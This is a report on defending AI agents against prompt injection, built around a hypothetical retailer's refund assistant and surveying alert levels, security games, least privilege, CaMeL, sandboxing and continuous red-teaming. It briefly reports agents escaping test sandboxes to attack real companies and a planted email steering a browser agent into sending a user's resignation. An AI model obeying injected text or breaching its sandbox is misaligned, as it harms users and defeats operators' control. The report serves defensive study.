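Nobody appears to have published alert levels of this kind for an AI system. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks have levels, but these depend mainly on a model's capabilities, so a wave of attacks does not by itself raise a model's level.

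The ladder below illustrates how the retailer might do it, and all the numbers are invented. Each level keeps the measures of the levels below it, as at a military base.

| Level | Trigger | What the retailer adds | Who may raise it | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, routine | None | A $50 cap on each automatic refund and an $8,000 cap on their daily total. Staff check one refund in 20, chosen at random, before payment. Engineers restore the assistant's instructions and permissions from a known good copy every month. | Always in force | Never |
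| 2, watch | The model's developer reports a new attack that works, or refund requests from new accounts double for a day | Staff check one refund in four. The cap for new accounts falls to $20. Restoration becomes weekly. | Any shift supervisor, or the monitoring software | After seven days, unless a supervisor records a fresh reason |
| 3, restricted | Staff confirm that someone obtained a refund by manipulating the assistant | A person approves every refund. The assistant stops reading attachments. Restoration becomes daily. | Any shift supervisor or the engineer on call | After three days, unless the head of customer service renews it |
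| 4, stopped | Customer records are leaking through the assistant, or the fraud continues at level 3 | Engineers cut the assistant off from email, records and refunds. Staff answer the inbox. | The engineer on call, alone | When engineers have closed the route and a colleague has checked, with a daily review by a director |

Like ALPHA, Level 2 is something the retailer could keep going indefinitely. Staff would check about 50 refunds a day, which takes around four hours. Level 3 takes the full 17 hours, so the retailer needs to know in advance whose other work will stop.

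The triggers are events that a supervisor can recognise on a night shift. In 1999 the Joint Chiefs of Staff could offer broad guidance and leave the rest to commanders, who had intelligence staff. A shift supervisor has no such staff and needs something closer to a rule. How much warning these events give is uncertain, and depends partly on what the model's developer sees across all its customers and is willing to share.

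Junior employees may raise the level without permission, as at a military base. The monitoring software may raise it only as far as level 2, because an attacker might want to cause disruption. If the software could stop the assistant on its own, a prankster could shut down the retailer's customer service by sending a few hundred clumsy attacks. The retailer accepts some delay at levels 3 and 4 so that a person can make the decision.

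Levels 2 and 3 end unless a manager decides to keep them. Level 4 stays in place until someone decides to end it, because reconnecting an assistant that is still leaking records would be worse than a few more days of slow replies.

The retailer can also follow the 2006 version of INFOCON and move to level 2 before the holiday sales, even if nobody has reported a threat, because a genuine rush of orders will hide a fraudulent one. It should practise the higher levels too. The Defense Department's 2006 standards require bases to exercise their plans at least once a year, including the measures up to CHARLIE. A retailer that runs level 3 for one afternoon each quarter will find out whether the approval screen works and whether the weekend staff have logins for it.

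### Measures that attackers cannot predict

A patient attacker can learn a ladder's pattern. A fraudster who knows that level 3 lapses after three days can wait until the fourth day. The retailer could let the level lapse at a random time between the third day and the sixth, so that the fraudster can't predict when it will end.

Military bases have a more general version of this. The Department of Defense requires them to use "random antiterrorism measures". At a minimum, they must carry out randomly chosen measures from higher levels. Guards at a base on ALPHA might search delivery vans one Tuesday morning and check every visitor's identity the following Saturday night. The department wants the measures, times and places to follow no set pattern. Terrorists who watch a base before attacking it then see strong security but no routine they can work around. In 2006 U.S. Strategic Command advised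 commanders to raise network levels at random times too, because raising them only before operations would give the operations away.

Random measures cost far less than keeping security permanently at a higher level. How well they protect depends on the probability of using each measure, and a branch of game theory called security games covers how to set those probabilities.

Suppose the retailer has one reviewer, who can watch only one of two channels at a time. A successful attack through the first channel is worth 10 to the attacker and one through the second is worth 4. An attack on the watched channel gains nothing. The attacker has studied the retailer for weeks and knows how often the reviewer watches each channel, but not which one the reviewer is watching now.

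If the reviewer always watches the first channel, the attacker uses the second and gets 4. If the reviewer instead watches the first channel with probability *p*, an attack there is worth 10 × (1 − *p*) on average, and an attack on the second is worth 4 × *p*. The attacker will choose whichever is larger, so the retailer does best by making the two equal, which happens when *p* is 10/14, or about 71%.

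| How often the reviewer watches the first channel | Average gain from attacking the first | Average gain from attacking the second | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Half the time | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 10/14 of the time | 2.86 | 2.86 | 2.86 |

With the right odds, the same reviewer concedes 2.86 instead of 4. A coin toss concedes 5, which is worse than not randomising, because it leaves the more valuable channel open half the time. Any probability of guarding that channel above 60% and below 100% improves on the fixed guard, so the retailer has some room for error. Randomising can still help if the retailer misjudges the values. If the second channel were really worth 8, the reviewer's 10/14 would concede 5.71, against 8 for a fixed guard on the first channel and 4.44 for the best odds.

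This kind of defence satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle, because the table already accounts for an attacker who knows the values, the method and the odds. The random draw is the key, and the retailer makes a new one each time. It has to stay secret until the attacker has committed to an attack. If the retailer pays unchecked refunds in seconds and checked ones in an hour, a fraudster can tell from the delay which claims a person is reading. Paying all refunds after the same delay solves this, but makes some honest customers wait longer.

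The example leaves out the penalty for attackers who are caught, which matters a great deal at a military base. Suppose an attacker who is caught loses an amount *c*. Attacking the first channel stops being worthwhile once the reviewer watches it with probability 10/(10 + *c*), and attacking the second stops being worthwhile at probability 4/(4 + *c*). A single reviewer on a random schedule can meet both conditions if *c* is at least the square root of 40, or about 6.3. An armed intruder at a base faces a penalty that large. But a fraudster with a thousand free email accounts loses only one of them and tries again, so random checks will deter far fewer of the people who write to the retailer.

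The checks can still expose such a fraudster. If staff check one refund in 20, they will miss a single fraudulent claim 95% of the time. But if someone obtains 14 fraudulent refunds, the chance that staff check at least one is about 51%, and with 50 it is about 92%. If the employee recognises the fraud, that one check moves the retailer to level 3.

### The Los Angeles airport

In August 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using odds of this kind to schedule their patrols. They had too few dog teams to cover all the terminals at once and too few officers to put a checkpoint on every road into the airport. Milind Tambe's research group at the University of Southern California built ARMOR, the program that produced the schedules.

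ARMOR treated the problem as a larger version of the two-channel game. It used estimates of how much an attack on each terminal or road would harm the airport and benefit several types of attacker. It then worked out the best odds, assuming the attacker would watch the patrols first and choose the most rewarding target, and drew a schedule from those odds. Police could overrule the schedule when they had a reason to, and the program warned them if their changes left it not random enough.

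The researchers found that ARMOR's schedules did better than ones that gave every location an equal chance, but they tested both against simulated attackers whose values and habits were built into the model. Like the coin toss in the smaller game, the result confirms that the weights matter, but not that real attackers think this way. Police also seized weapons at the checkpoints, but seizures depend on how many armed drivers happen to come through as well as on the schedule, and most of those drivers were presumably not planning to attack an airport. Terrorist attacks on any one airport are so rare that comparing their number before and after 2007 would show very little. ARMOR is good evidence that a working police force can operate on a random schedule, but much weaker evidence that the schedule prevented an attack.

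A retailer is better placed to find out, because it handles thousands of refunds a month. It could check refunds by the old schedule in some weeks and the new one in others, then compare the losses it later discovers.

### Levels that never come down

The best-known failure of alert levels is the Homeland Security Advisory System, which the US government introduced in March 2002, after the September 11 attacks. It had five colours, from green for a low risk of terrorism to red for a severe one. In nine years the national level never fell below yellow, the middle colour. Officials raised it to orange several times and later lowered it. They used red once, in August 2006, for flights from Britain, after British police uncovered a plot to blow up airliners. They raised other flights to orange that month, and the aviation sector was still at orange when the government abandoned the system in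 2011.

Officials tend to leave the level raised because they will be blamed if they lower it a week before an attack, but will probably never have to explain leaving it up for an extra year. But people stop paying attention to a warning that never changes. The colours were also weaker than FPCON levels because most members of the public had nothing in particular to do when the colour changed, whereas a guard whose base moves to BRAVO has a list of 20 additional measures.

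The system that replaced the colours attached an end date to every alert, but officials then issued no alerts for more than four years. In December 2015 they added a less urgent notice, the bulletin, for general trends that did not justify an alert. End dates make it harder for a level to stay up through inertia, but they do not help officials decide when to raise it. The retailer could likewise fail to raise its level when it should if supervisors found level 3 so disruptive that they stopped confirming frauds.

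Long alerts also wear people out. After a month at level 3, the retailer's staff would have approved about 6,000 refunds. If only a handful were fraudulent, many employees would be clicking "approve" without reading, and the retailer would be paying for 17 hours of checking a day without getting it. It can measure this by slipping a few fake claims into the queue and counting how many the staff catch. If they start catching fewer, returning to level 2 with random checks may give more protection than staying at level 3. The Defense Department gave its commanders similar advice in 2006.

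Some attacks come without warning, and a ladder cannot fully deal with them. Suppose the retailer would lose $90,000 a year to fraud at its baseline, and only a third of that comes in waves that last long enough for someone to notice and respond. Then higher levels, however strict, can save at most $30,000 a year. Reducing the remaining $60,000 depends entirely on level 1. Level 1 is also the only defence in the first hours of any wave, before a supervisor has seen it, and attacks on software can be over much faster than attacks on bases.

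An operator can therefore use alert levels to save money and staff time, but it cannot let the baseline fall below what it needs to survive the first attack. If a fraudster gets past the assistant's guardrails at midnight and nobody notices until the next evening, the retailer will lose at most $8,000 in automatic refunds for each calendar day the attack spans, because the cap on the daily total applies at every alert level.

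## Assuming an attack will succeed and limiting the damage

Some security engineers would build the whole system out of limits like the retailer's daily cap on refunds. They ask how much harm an attacker could cause after taking control of the model. To answer, they have to know their own system thoroughly, but they don't have to estimate how capable the attacker is.

### Why prompt injection may never be fixed

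The best-known case for assuming an attack will succeed and limiting the damage is *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025. In it, David C warned engineers against likening prompt injection to SQL injection, a comparison many of them found natural.

Programs use SQL to query databases. A carelessly written website builds each query by pasting whatever a visitor types into the middle of a command. A visitor who types the right characters can end that command early and add another, and the database will run both. Parameterised queries prevent this. The website first sends the command with blanks for the visitor's data, and the database interprets the command before any data arrives. The database then treats anything the visitor typed only as data, even if it contains SQL commands.

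A language model has no separate place for untrusted text. Software joins the operator's instructions and a customer's email into one sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and the model predicts the next token from everything so far. The operator can put markers around the email, and the developer can train the model to give less weight to instructions inside them. Both measures make an attack harder, but the markers are just more tokens in the same sequence, and they influence the prediction without controlling it. David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be fixed as completely as SQL injection.

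David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that a user with less authority tricks into misusing its own. Norm Hardy gave the standard example in 1988. A compiler had permission to write to the directory that held a company's billing records. A user told it to save some routine output under the name of the billing file, and it overwrote the bills. Programmers can fix a deputy like this by making it use the user's own permissions for the user's files. David C argues that a language model stays confusable after every fix, because nothing inside it reliably separates its operator's instructions from a stranger's.

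If a model can use a tool, the operator should assume that an attacker who gets text in front of the model can use the tool directly. David C would put most of the design effort into deterministic safeguards, which are limits enforced by ordinary code outside the model, so that no wording can bypass them. Some risk will remain after all chosen defences are in place, and if the operator cannot tolerate it, the task may be a poor use for a language model.

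The argument depends on how models work today, which researchers are trying to change. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026), a post from the software company's research group, describes a technique called ASIDE that alters the numerical form of every data token, so that the application decides what counts as data. Red Hat finds it promising but imperfect. Another technique trains models to rank instructions by their source. It succeeded about 95% of the time on its best benchmark and 72% on some others. Even a 99.9% success rate would let through about one hostile email in 1,000. An operator choosing its defences now shouldn't rely on the NCSC's premise becoming out of date.

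### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access its task requires, and only for as long as the task requires it. The refund assistant needs to see the orders of the customer who is writing, but not other customers' records. It doesn't need the refund tool when the customer only wants to know where a parcel is.

Cyber security agencies from the United States, the UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand put least privilege near the centre of their joint guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. The US National Security Agency announced the guidance on 30 April 2026 (Edwards, 2026, *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security*), and Australia's cyber security centre, ASD's ACSC (2026), followed on 1 May.

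The text that ASD's ACSC published includes a scenario similar to the retailer's situation. A company uses an agent to sort support tickets and look up accounts. It adds a scheduling component from another supplier without properly reviewing what it can access, and the system checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker takes over the component, uses account functions that should have required a new permission check each time, and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The company could have stopped the attack by checking every request separately, or contained it by preventing the support agent from accessing the refund system.

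The agencies sort the dangers into five groups: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. They recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving one broad or unrestricted access. Read literally, this rules out the refund assistant as the retailer first built it, since it handles money and customer records. The agencies also recommend dozens of measures, including filters, but give little indication of which to adopt first. Their guidance rests on expert judgement rather than measurement. The scenarios are hypothetical, and the agencies concede that current tests make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably.

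Most organisations apply least privilege by setting a program's access once, according to its job. David C reports a stricter rule that Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, worked out with Baibhav Bista in an online discussion. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. While an assistant reads a customer's email, it may do only what the customer could do alone. If the customer has forwarded a message from a courier, the limit should logically drop further, to what the customer and the courier are both entitled to do, which is very little. The limit also has to remain in place for as long as the text is in the model's context, because instructions in the text can take effect long after the model first reads them.

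A cruder rule is easier to check. Red Hat credits Tim Kellogg with the idea that no agent should combine untrusted input, access to sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or send data out. The original refund assistant has all three. Operators can easily misjudge the third, because even an agent with read-only access can do harm. If it can request web pages, it can leak private data through the addresses it requests, as the security consultant Heaton (2026) points out in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*.

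### Planning before reading

Giving a model powerful tools is unsafe once it has read a stranger's text, but the model can do its planning beforehand. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system built on this idea at Google and ETH Zurich. Suppose an employee asks an office assistant to find a courier's latest invoice in the inbox and send it to the accounts department. CaMeL would handle the request roughly as follows.

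1. A planning model receives the employee's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that finds the courier's newest email, takes out the invoice and sends it to accounts.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program line by line.
3. When a line requires someone to read the email, the interpreter passes the email to a separate model that has no tools. This model returns only the item that the line asked for.
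4. The interpreter labels each item with its source and with who may see it.
5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter compares the labels with the operator's policies. If the policies forbid the action, it blocks the action or asks the employee.

If the courier's email contains hidden instructions to send out the customer list, they have no effect, because the program has no line of code that sends the list and the model that read the email has no tools.

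Hidden text can still corrupt an item. If the employee had asked the assistant to send the invoice to whatever address the courier gave, an attacker could have supplied the address, and the program would have run as planned. The labels record that the address came from an outside email and that the invoice is confidential, so a policy can stop the assistant from sending the invoice to that address. Computer scientists call such labels capabilities. Hardy recommended them for the confused deputy, and CaMeL takes its name from them.

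Later in 2025, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, some of whom had worked on CaMeL, described six patterns in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. All six follow from the principle that once a model has taken in untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a consequential action.

| Pattern | How it works | Where the retailer might use it |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks an action from a fixed list and never reads the result | Sending a customer to the right help page |
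| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads anything untrusted | Reading the day's complaints and posting a summary for staff |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, and the system combines the answers | Counting how many of 500 reviews mention a broken kettle |
| Dual model | One model has tools but never reads untrusted text, while another reads the text but has no tools | Filing a complaint with the right team |
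| Code then execute | A model writes a program before any reading starts, as in CaMeL | Forwarding the courier's invoice |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's words once it has turned them into a request | Answering a question about stock from the product database |

An action selector is almost immune to injection, but it can only match a plain-English request to an action on a fixed list. Patterns that allow more useful work also give an attacker more to influence. In a plan-then-execute system, for instance, a hostile complaint can distort the summary that staff read, even though it can't add an action.

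CaMeL also assumes that the operator trusts the user. The refund assistant has no trusted user, because the customer who makes the request also writes the text that might be hostile. The retailer therefore has to write the plan once, for all customers.

### What the separation costs

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. An agent completed 84% of the tasks with no defence and 77% with CaMeL. The first version of their paper, three months earlier, had reported only 67% with CaMeL. A typical task also used nearly three times as many tokens with CaMeL, which raises the operator's costs.

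CaMeL has particular trouble with tasks whose steps depend on the untrusted text, as when a user asks the agent to do whatever an email requests. Agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen face this problem constantly, because each click depends on what has just appeared. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster et al., 2026) describes a design in which a planner writes out the possible branches of a task in advance. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, the design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could still steer the agent into the wrong branch by altering what appeared on the screen.

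Red Hat describes another recent design, type-directed privilege separation. A model without privileges turns risky text into restricted forms, such as a number or a choice from a list, and a privileged model then acts on those forms. This sharply reduced successful injections in benchmarks, but it made some agents worse at their tasks because the restricted forms left out useful context. Red Hat does not quantify the loss. Engineers also have to design the forms for each application.

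The 92% and the 57% come from different tests, so comparing them doesn't show which design is better. They do suggest that separation involves a much smaller tradeoff when engineers can plan a job in advance.

### Sandboxes, human approval and the off switch

Patterns like these control what a model can request. A sandbox is a closed environment that controls what the agent's software can reach if the pattern fails. The NCSC made sandboxes a major part of its interim advice, which it published on 20 August 2026 after several incidents in which AI systems did things nobody had approved (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*).

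Turner gives the fullest account of the advice in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. An operator should first decide how much autonomy the agent needs, then always run it in a sandbox and deny network connections unless the task requires them. Heaton describes the NCSC's four levels of network access. At level 1 the agent can reach the whole internet, at level 2 only approved destinations, and at level 3 only the service that runs the model. At level 4 the model runs inside the sandbox, and the agent can reach nothing outside it. The retailer rents its model from a developer, so it can't go beyond level 3. It could apply level 3 to the part of the system that reads email if ordinary code delivers the messages.

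Two AI laboratories have admitted that agents they were testing escaped their sandboxes and attacked real companies. Heaton's consultancy blames a boundary that people assumed existed without checking. The NCSC warns that agents may find weaknesses in the controls placed on them, so it wants several layers of isolation and regular checks that each layer works. It also wants each agent to have its own identity and short-lived logins. A separate program can insert the login into each request, so the agent never holds a password it could leak.

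People can approve each of an agent's actions beforehand, watch the agent and intervene, or let it run without review. The NCSC recommends human oversight for riskier uses. The joint guidance adds that designers or operators must decide which actions need approval, because otherwise an agent controlled by an attacker would make that decision. The guidance singles out actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting important records.

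Finally, the operator must be able to stop the agent at once. Turner reports that ending the agent's own process may not be enough. Engineers may also need to cut its network access and its connection to the model. The retailer's on-call engineer could also revoke the assistant's login to the refund system so that queued requests fail.

The NCSC said formal guidance would replace the August advice. In November, Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment* still described the advice as interim, and no formal version appears to have followed.

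### The refund assistant redesigned

Suppose the retailer already has the routine limits from its alert ladder: $50 per automatic refund, $8,000 a day in total, and a staff check on one refund in 20. A single model can still read the email, search the whole customer database, write to any address and send refunds to any account.

An attacker who fully controls that model could take the $8,000 in 160 refunds. Staff would check about eight of them, so they would probably discover the fraud that day. But none of these limits applies to customer records, and the assistant could email out thousands of them in the first hour.

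The redesigned system gives most of the work to ordinary code.

1. Code matches each email to a customer account. Because senders can forge an address, anyone who wants a refund must confirm the request by logging in to the retailer's website.
2. A model with no tools receives the email and that customer's recent orders. It fills in a form by choosing a type of request, an order and a reason from fixed lists. The form has no space for free text.
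3. Code checks that the order belongs to the customer, is recent enough and has not already been refunded. It takes the amount from the order record, applies the caps and returns the money to the card that paid.
4. Code sends a standard reply to the address on the account, with the order number and amount filled in.
5. An employee handles any refund above $50 and any email that doesn't fit the form.

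Refunds leave in one batch each evening, which gives staff a few hours to cancel them.

| What the attacker wants | What full control of the model allowed before | What it allows after the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Up to $8,000 a day, paid to any account | Refunds on the attacker's own recent orders, once each, to the card that paid |
| Customer records | Any record in the database, sent anywhere | Nothing beyond the attacker's own orders |
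| The retailer's name as sender | Any message to any address | A standard reply to the address on the account |
| An embarrassing reply | Anything the model can write | The wrong standard reply |
| Disruption | A flooded inbox and a large bill for the model | Much the same, plus a queue of odd emails for staff |

An attacker who controls the new model can do little except fill in a form dishonestly, which any customer can do by lying about a broken kettle. The redesign doesn't prevent such lies, and it does little to stop a thief who has stolen a customer's password. It also depends on the ordinary code being correct, since an error in matching emails to accounts could expose the wrong person's orders. The retailer can judge the remaining risk by asking whether it would publish the form as a self-service page on its website; if it wouldn't, the limits are still too loose.

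This protection makes more work for staff, and customers now get a standard reply instead of one written for them. If the retailer receives 2,000 emails a day and one in 20 doesn't fit the form, staff have 100 to answer, which takes more than eight hours at five minutes each.

### Jobs that need broad access

The refund assistant is easy to confine because its job is narrow. Critics reply that the most valuable agents have the widest access, such as an assistant that handles an executive's email, calendar and travel, or one that reads web pages and then writes and runs software. An executive would have little use for an assistant that couldn't act on what it read.

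The OSWorld result supports this objection, and so does the way organisations behave. In another of the joint guidance's invented scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts to reduce friction, and never reviews that access. The motive is common. A company that follows the NCSC's advice and declines a risky use may see a competitor accept the risk and profit from it for years.

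Limits do make an agent less useful for broad jobs, but that doesn't make broad access any safer. An operator can often recover some of that usefulness by splitting a job into sessions with different access. The executive's assistant could research hotels in one session that has web access and no private data, then book in another that has the calendar and a payment card but can reach only the chosen hotel's booking service. The executive would have to pick the hotel between sessions, which is a small inconvenience. If a job can't be split this way, the operator has to decide whether the agent is useful enough to justify risking the worst harm an attacker could do with it.

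### People who approve without reading

Human approval is an imperfect safeguard for jobs like these because approvers tire, as the retailer's staff would during a long spell at level 3. In its summary of the joint guidance, the NCSC warns that agents can act faster than people can review their actions, Infosecurity Magazine reports. Debenedetti and colleagues also list user fatigue as an unsolved problem for CaMeL, because its policies can produce many requests for permission.

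So far, medicine offers better evidence of the effect than AI does. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed studies of software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions, and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the warnings. Many warnings were irrelevant, so overriding them was often correct, but a doctor who gets used to dismissing irrelevant warnings can easily dismiss an important one.

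Approval therefore works best when it is rare. In the redesigned system, code settles small refunds and staff review only large or unusual ones. If the model writes the summary on the approval screen, an attacker who controls the model also controls the summary, so the screen should show the order, the amount and the customer's past refunds directly from the retailer's records, with the email underneath. Even then, the retailer should expect approval to catch only some attacks and set its caps as if the approver will miss the next one.

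### When the harm is in the text

Limits on tools help least when the damage comes from what the model writes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for wrong information its website chatbot gave a passenger about discounted fares for bereaved travellers, and ordered the airline to pay him about C$812. Nobody had attacked the chatbot, and it had not issued a refund or opened any records. CaMeL would not have helped, because it is not designed to stop attacks that change only the text a user reads, such as a false summary of an email.

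The retailer avoided most of this by giving up free text, which it could do because a refund assistant needs to say only a few things. If it later wants to send personal replies, it can have a model draft each one with access to only that customer's orders, have code remove any links, and send the reply only to that customer. A hostile passage in a forwarded email could still produce a rude or false reply, but only that customer would receive it.

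An operator whose product is open-ended conversation can't fall back on standard replies. If a jailbreak gets a general chatbot to explain how to make a weapon, the harm is done once the user has read the answer, even if the chatbot has no access to email or money. The operator can restrict its most capable model to vetted users and limit how many questions each account may ask. Beyond that, it has to rely on guardrails that will sometimes fail and on repairing them quickly.

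## Finding and closing weaknesses continuously

Guardrails that sometimes fail can still protect an operator that repairs them quickly. Suppose two retailers run refund assistants with the same undiscovered weaknesses. One takes 30 days to close a weakness after someone starts exploiting it, and the other takes two. A tester who attacked both assistants once might find no difference between them, but attackers would have 15 times as long to exploit each weakness at the slower retailer.

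For decades, makers of ordinary software have issued patches as people found flaws. These flaws usually have a definite fix, but a prompt that fools a model tends to have countless close variants that also work. It therefore matters whether developers could ever fix every weakness.

### A proof that guardrails are never complete

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, argues that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. He circulated *Robust AI Security and Alignment* as a preprint in 2025, and the journal IEEE Security & Privacy published his article in May 2026. In June, NIST announced the work as a mathematical proof of this claim and urged operators to give up "one and done" security.

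The logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent, finite set of rules for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Vassilev's preprint adapts Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of this result, which concerns the length of computer programs.

1. A policy makes some prompts unacceptable. There are infinitely many of these, because anyone can lengthen an unacceptable prompt by putting harmless text in front of it.
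2. Choose a large number *n*. Only finitely many programs are *n* bits long or shorter, and each prints at most one prompt. Infinitely many unacceptable prompts are therefore too complicated for any program that short to print.
3. Imagine a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a valid proof. Now write a search program that goes through the unacceptable prompts and all possible proofs. It stops when the checker accepts a proof that some prompt is too complicated for a program of *n* bits, and prints that prompt.
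4. The search program is short. It has to contain the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits, plus a fixed amount of other code. If *n* is a million, the number takes only 20 bits.
5. If the search succeeded, a short program would have printed a prompt that no short program can print. So the search never succeeds, and the checker can't confirm any of these true statements.

Vassilev regards his main assumption, that AI systems work by computation, as minimal. The first version of the theorem also allows prompts of any length and unlimited computing power. A second version covers real models, which accept a limited amount of text at once. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so in principle a long enough list could include every bad one. Vassilev answers that current models accept so much text that nobody has the resources to test every string that would fit.

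After the last step, the preprint moves from unprovable statements about prompts to prompts that "will evade any policy", without showing that the prompts in those statements are the ones that evade. The checker fails to prove that a prompt is complicated, but a filter can block a prompt without knowing how complicated it is. A filter that blocks every message is a counterexample, because it is one finite rule and no prompt can evade it. To rule out such a filter, the theorem would have to require that the system stay useful, which it doesn't. The search program also has to tell unacceptable prompts from all the others, and a program that could do that would already be a perfect filter.

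The conclusion may well be right anyway, because people who build these defences reached it from experience. Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025) write in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* that they know of no detection system that attackers can't bypass under some conditions. OpenAI doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection. Both sell AI products, so they have good commercial reasons to claim the opposite.

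Vassilev defines guardrails broadly, including approval procedures, access rules and network protections as well as filters. He told NIST that some prompt could defeat "any defensive infrastructure" around an AI system. His mathematics doesn't support this for deterministic safeguards such as the retailer's $50 cap, which doesn't depend on interpreting an email. An attacker might still find a bug in the code, but developers could fix it like any other software flaw.

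The proof also doesn't establish how hard a weakness is to find. A prompt that a student could find in an afternoon counts as an exception, and so does one that would take every computer on Earth a century to find. Vassilev notes that he doesn't show attackers how to find a weakness, and that an update can stop attacks that used to work. He recommends constant red-teaming (having people or programs attack the system on its owner's behalf), constant updates, and preparation to limit damage and recover quickly. He told NIST that the aim is to make a new exploit require more resources than attackers have. Whether an operator can achieve this depends on how fast it works and what its attackers stand to gain.

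### From a new attack to a new rule

Swanda and colleagues at Cisco, which runs guardrails for other companies, borrowed much of their process from antivirus makers. Every night, their software collects the past day's research papers, security blogs and vulnerability reports. The team adds its own research and, where customers allow it, logs of the prompts sent to their systems.

A formula then scores each new attack from 0 to 5, based on how dangerous the technique is, which models it affects, how credible the source is and how easily someone could carry it out. Analysts review the attacks that score above a threshold. An attack with top marks for everything scores 5, but only about 3.7 if its source rates 1 for credibility. Unreviewed research papers get low credibility ratings, which saves analysts from chasing theoretical attacks. However, attackers can read the same papers, and an attack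 that works is dangerous even if its source has a low rating.

The team makes two kinds of repair. The first is a signature, a rule that matches text typical of the attack. Its effects are easy to predict, so the team can release it quickly, but it catches little beyond the attack it describes. The second is a retrained detection model. Software applies the new technique to many different harmful requests, and the team trains the model on the results. The model can then recognise similar attacks that are worded differently. Releasing it safely takes several days to several weeks.

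Much of that time is spent looking for side effects, because a retrained model may block messages that its predecessor allowed. The team first runs the new version on stored prompts and examines the differences. They then run it in "shadow mode", in which the model judges live messages but can't block any. Customers move over gradually, and the old version stays available in case something goes wrong. Swanda and colleagues cite as a warning the faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike released in July 2024, which crashed Windows computers around the world. Swanda and colleagues don't report measured repair times of their own or the number of attacks they stopped.

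A developer can also look for attacks before criminals use them. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI does this for its browser agent, which reads web pages and clicks on the user's behalf. OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent. The attacking model proposes a hidden instruction, gets a simulation of how the agent would reason and act, and tries again. In one test, a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive, when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI retrained the agent against the new attacks, released the retrained version to all Atlas users and strengthened the safeguards around the model. OpenAI hopes to stay ahead of outside attackers because it has more computing power and can see the agent's private reasoning, which they can't.

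*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a similar cycle for Google's office software. Google's engineers gather attacks from their own red teams, paid outside researchers and public reports, then reproduce each one and assign someone to deal with it. They generate variants of the attack and keep some out of training so that they can test the repair on them. They also run simulated attacks on programs such as Gmail with and without the new defence. In urgent cases they first change settings, such as the rules for when the agent must ask the user for confirmation, because this is faster than retraining a model.

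Neither OpenAI nor Gavish reports how long it took to fix a weakness after it was found, which is what an operator relying on this approach would most want to know.

The retailer can't retrain its developer's model, but it can run a small version of the cycle. It could keep logs long enough to trace an attack back to its first use, save a few thousand genuine emails for testing new rules, and pay outsiders to attack the assistant each month. It also needs an employee who reads the developer's security notices and has the authority to release a rule the same day, because otherwise even a good test report can go weeks without anyone acting on it.

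### False refusals and computing costs

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on how several rounds of repair affected refusals and running costs. Its "constitutional classifiers" are separate models that check conversations for forbidden content, mainly about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

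*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers found attacks that looked harmless when a classifier checked only the question or only the answer. Anthropic responded with a classifier that checks both together, but it needed 50% more compute. The engineers then added a less compute-intensive classifier in front of it, so that only about a tenth of conversations reached the second one. In the final version, the first check reuses numbers that the main model has already computed while writing its answer, so it adds almost no compute.

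| Version | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million test attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer checked separately | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer checked together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, expensive one if needed | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Check inside the main model first, expensive classifier if needed | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

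The reduction in computation is impressive, but the fall in refusals is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their final rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own test of the older design gave 0.073%. It is also uncertain whether the final version is more robust than the second. In about 198,000 attempts on the final version, testers found one serious weakness, meaning an attack that got usefully detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. If the true rate were still the second version's 8.9 per million, they would find one or none about 48% of the time.

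If a retailer receives 2,000 emails a day, a rule that wrongly blocks 0.05% of them turns away one customer a day. If the retailer adds one such rule every week, and each blocks different emails, it will be turning away 52 customers a day by the end of the year. It therefore has to retire old rules as well as write new ones.

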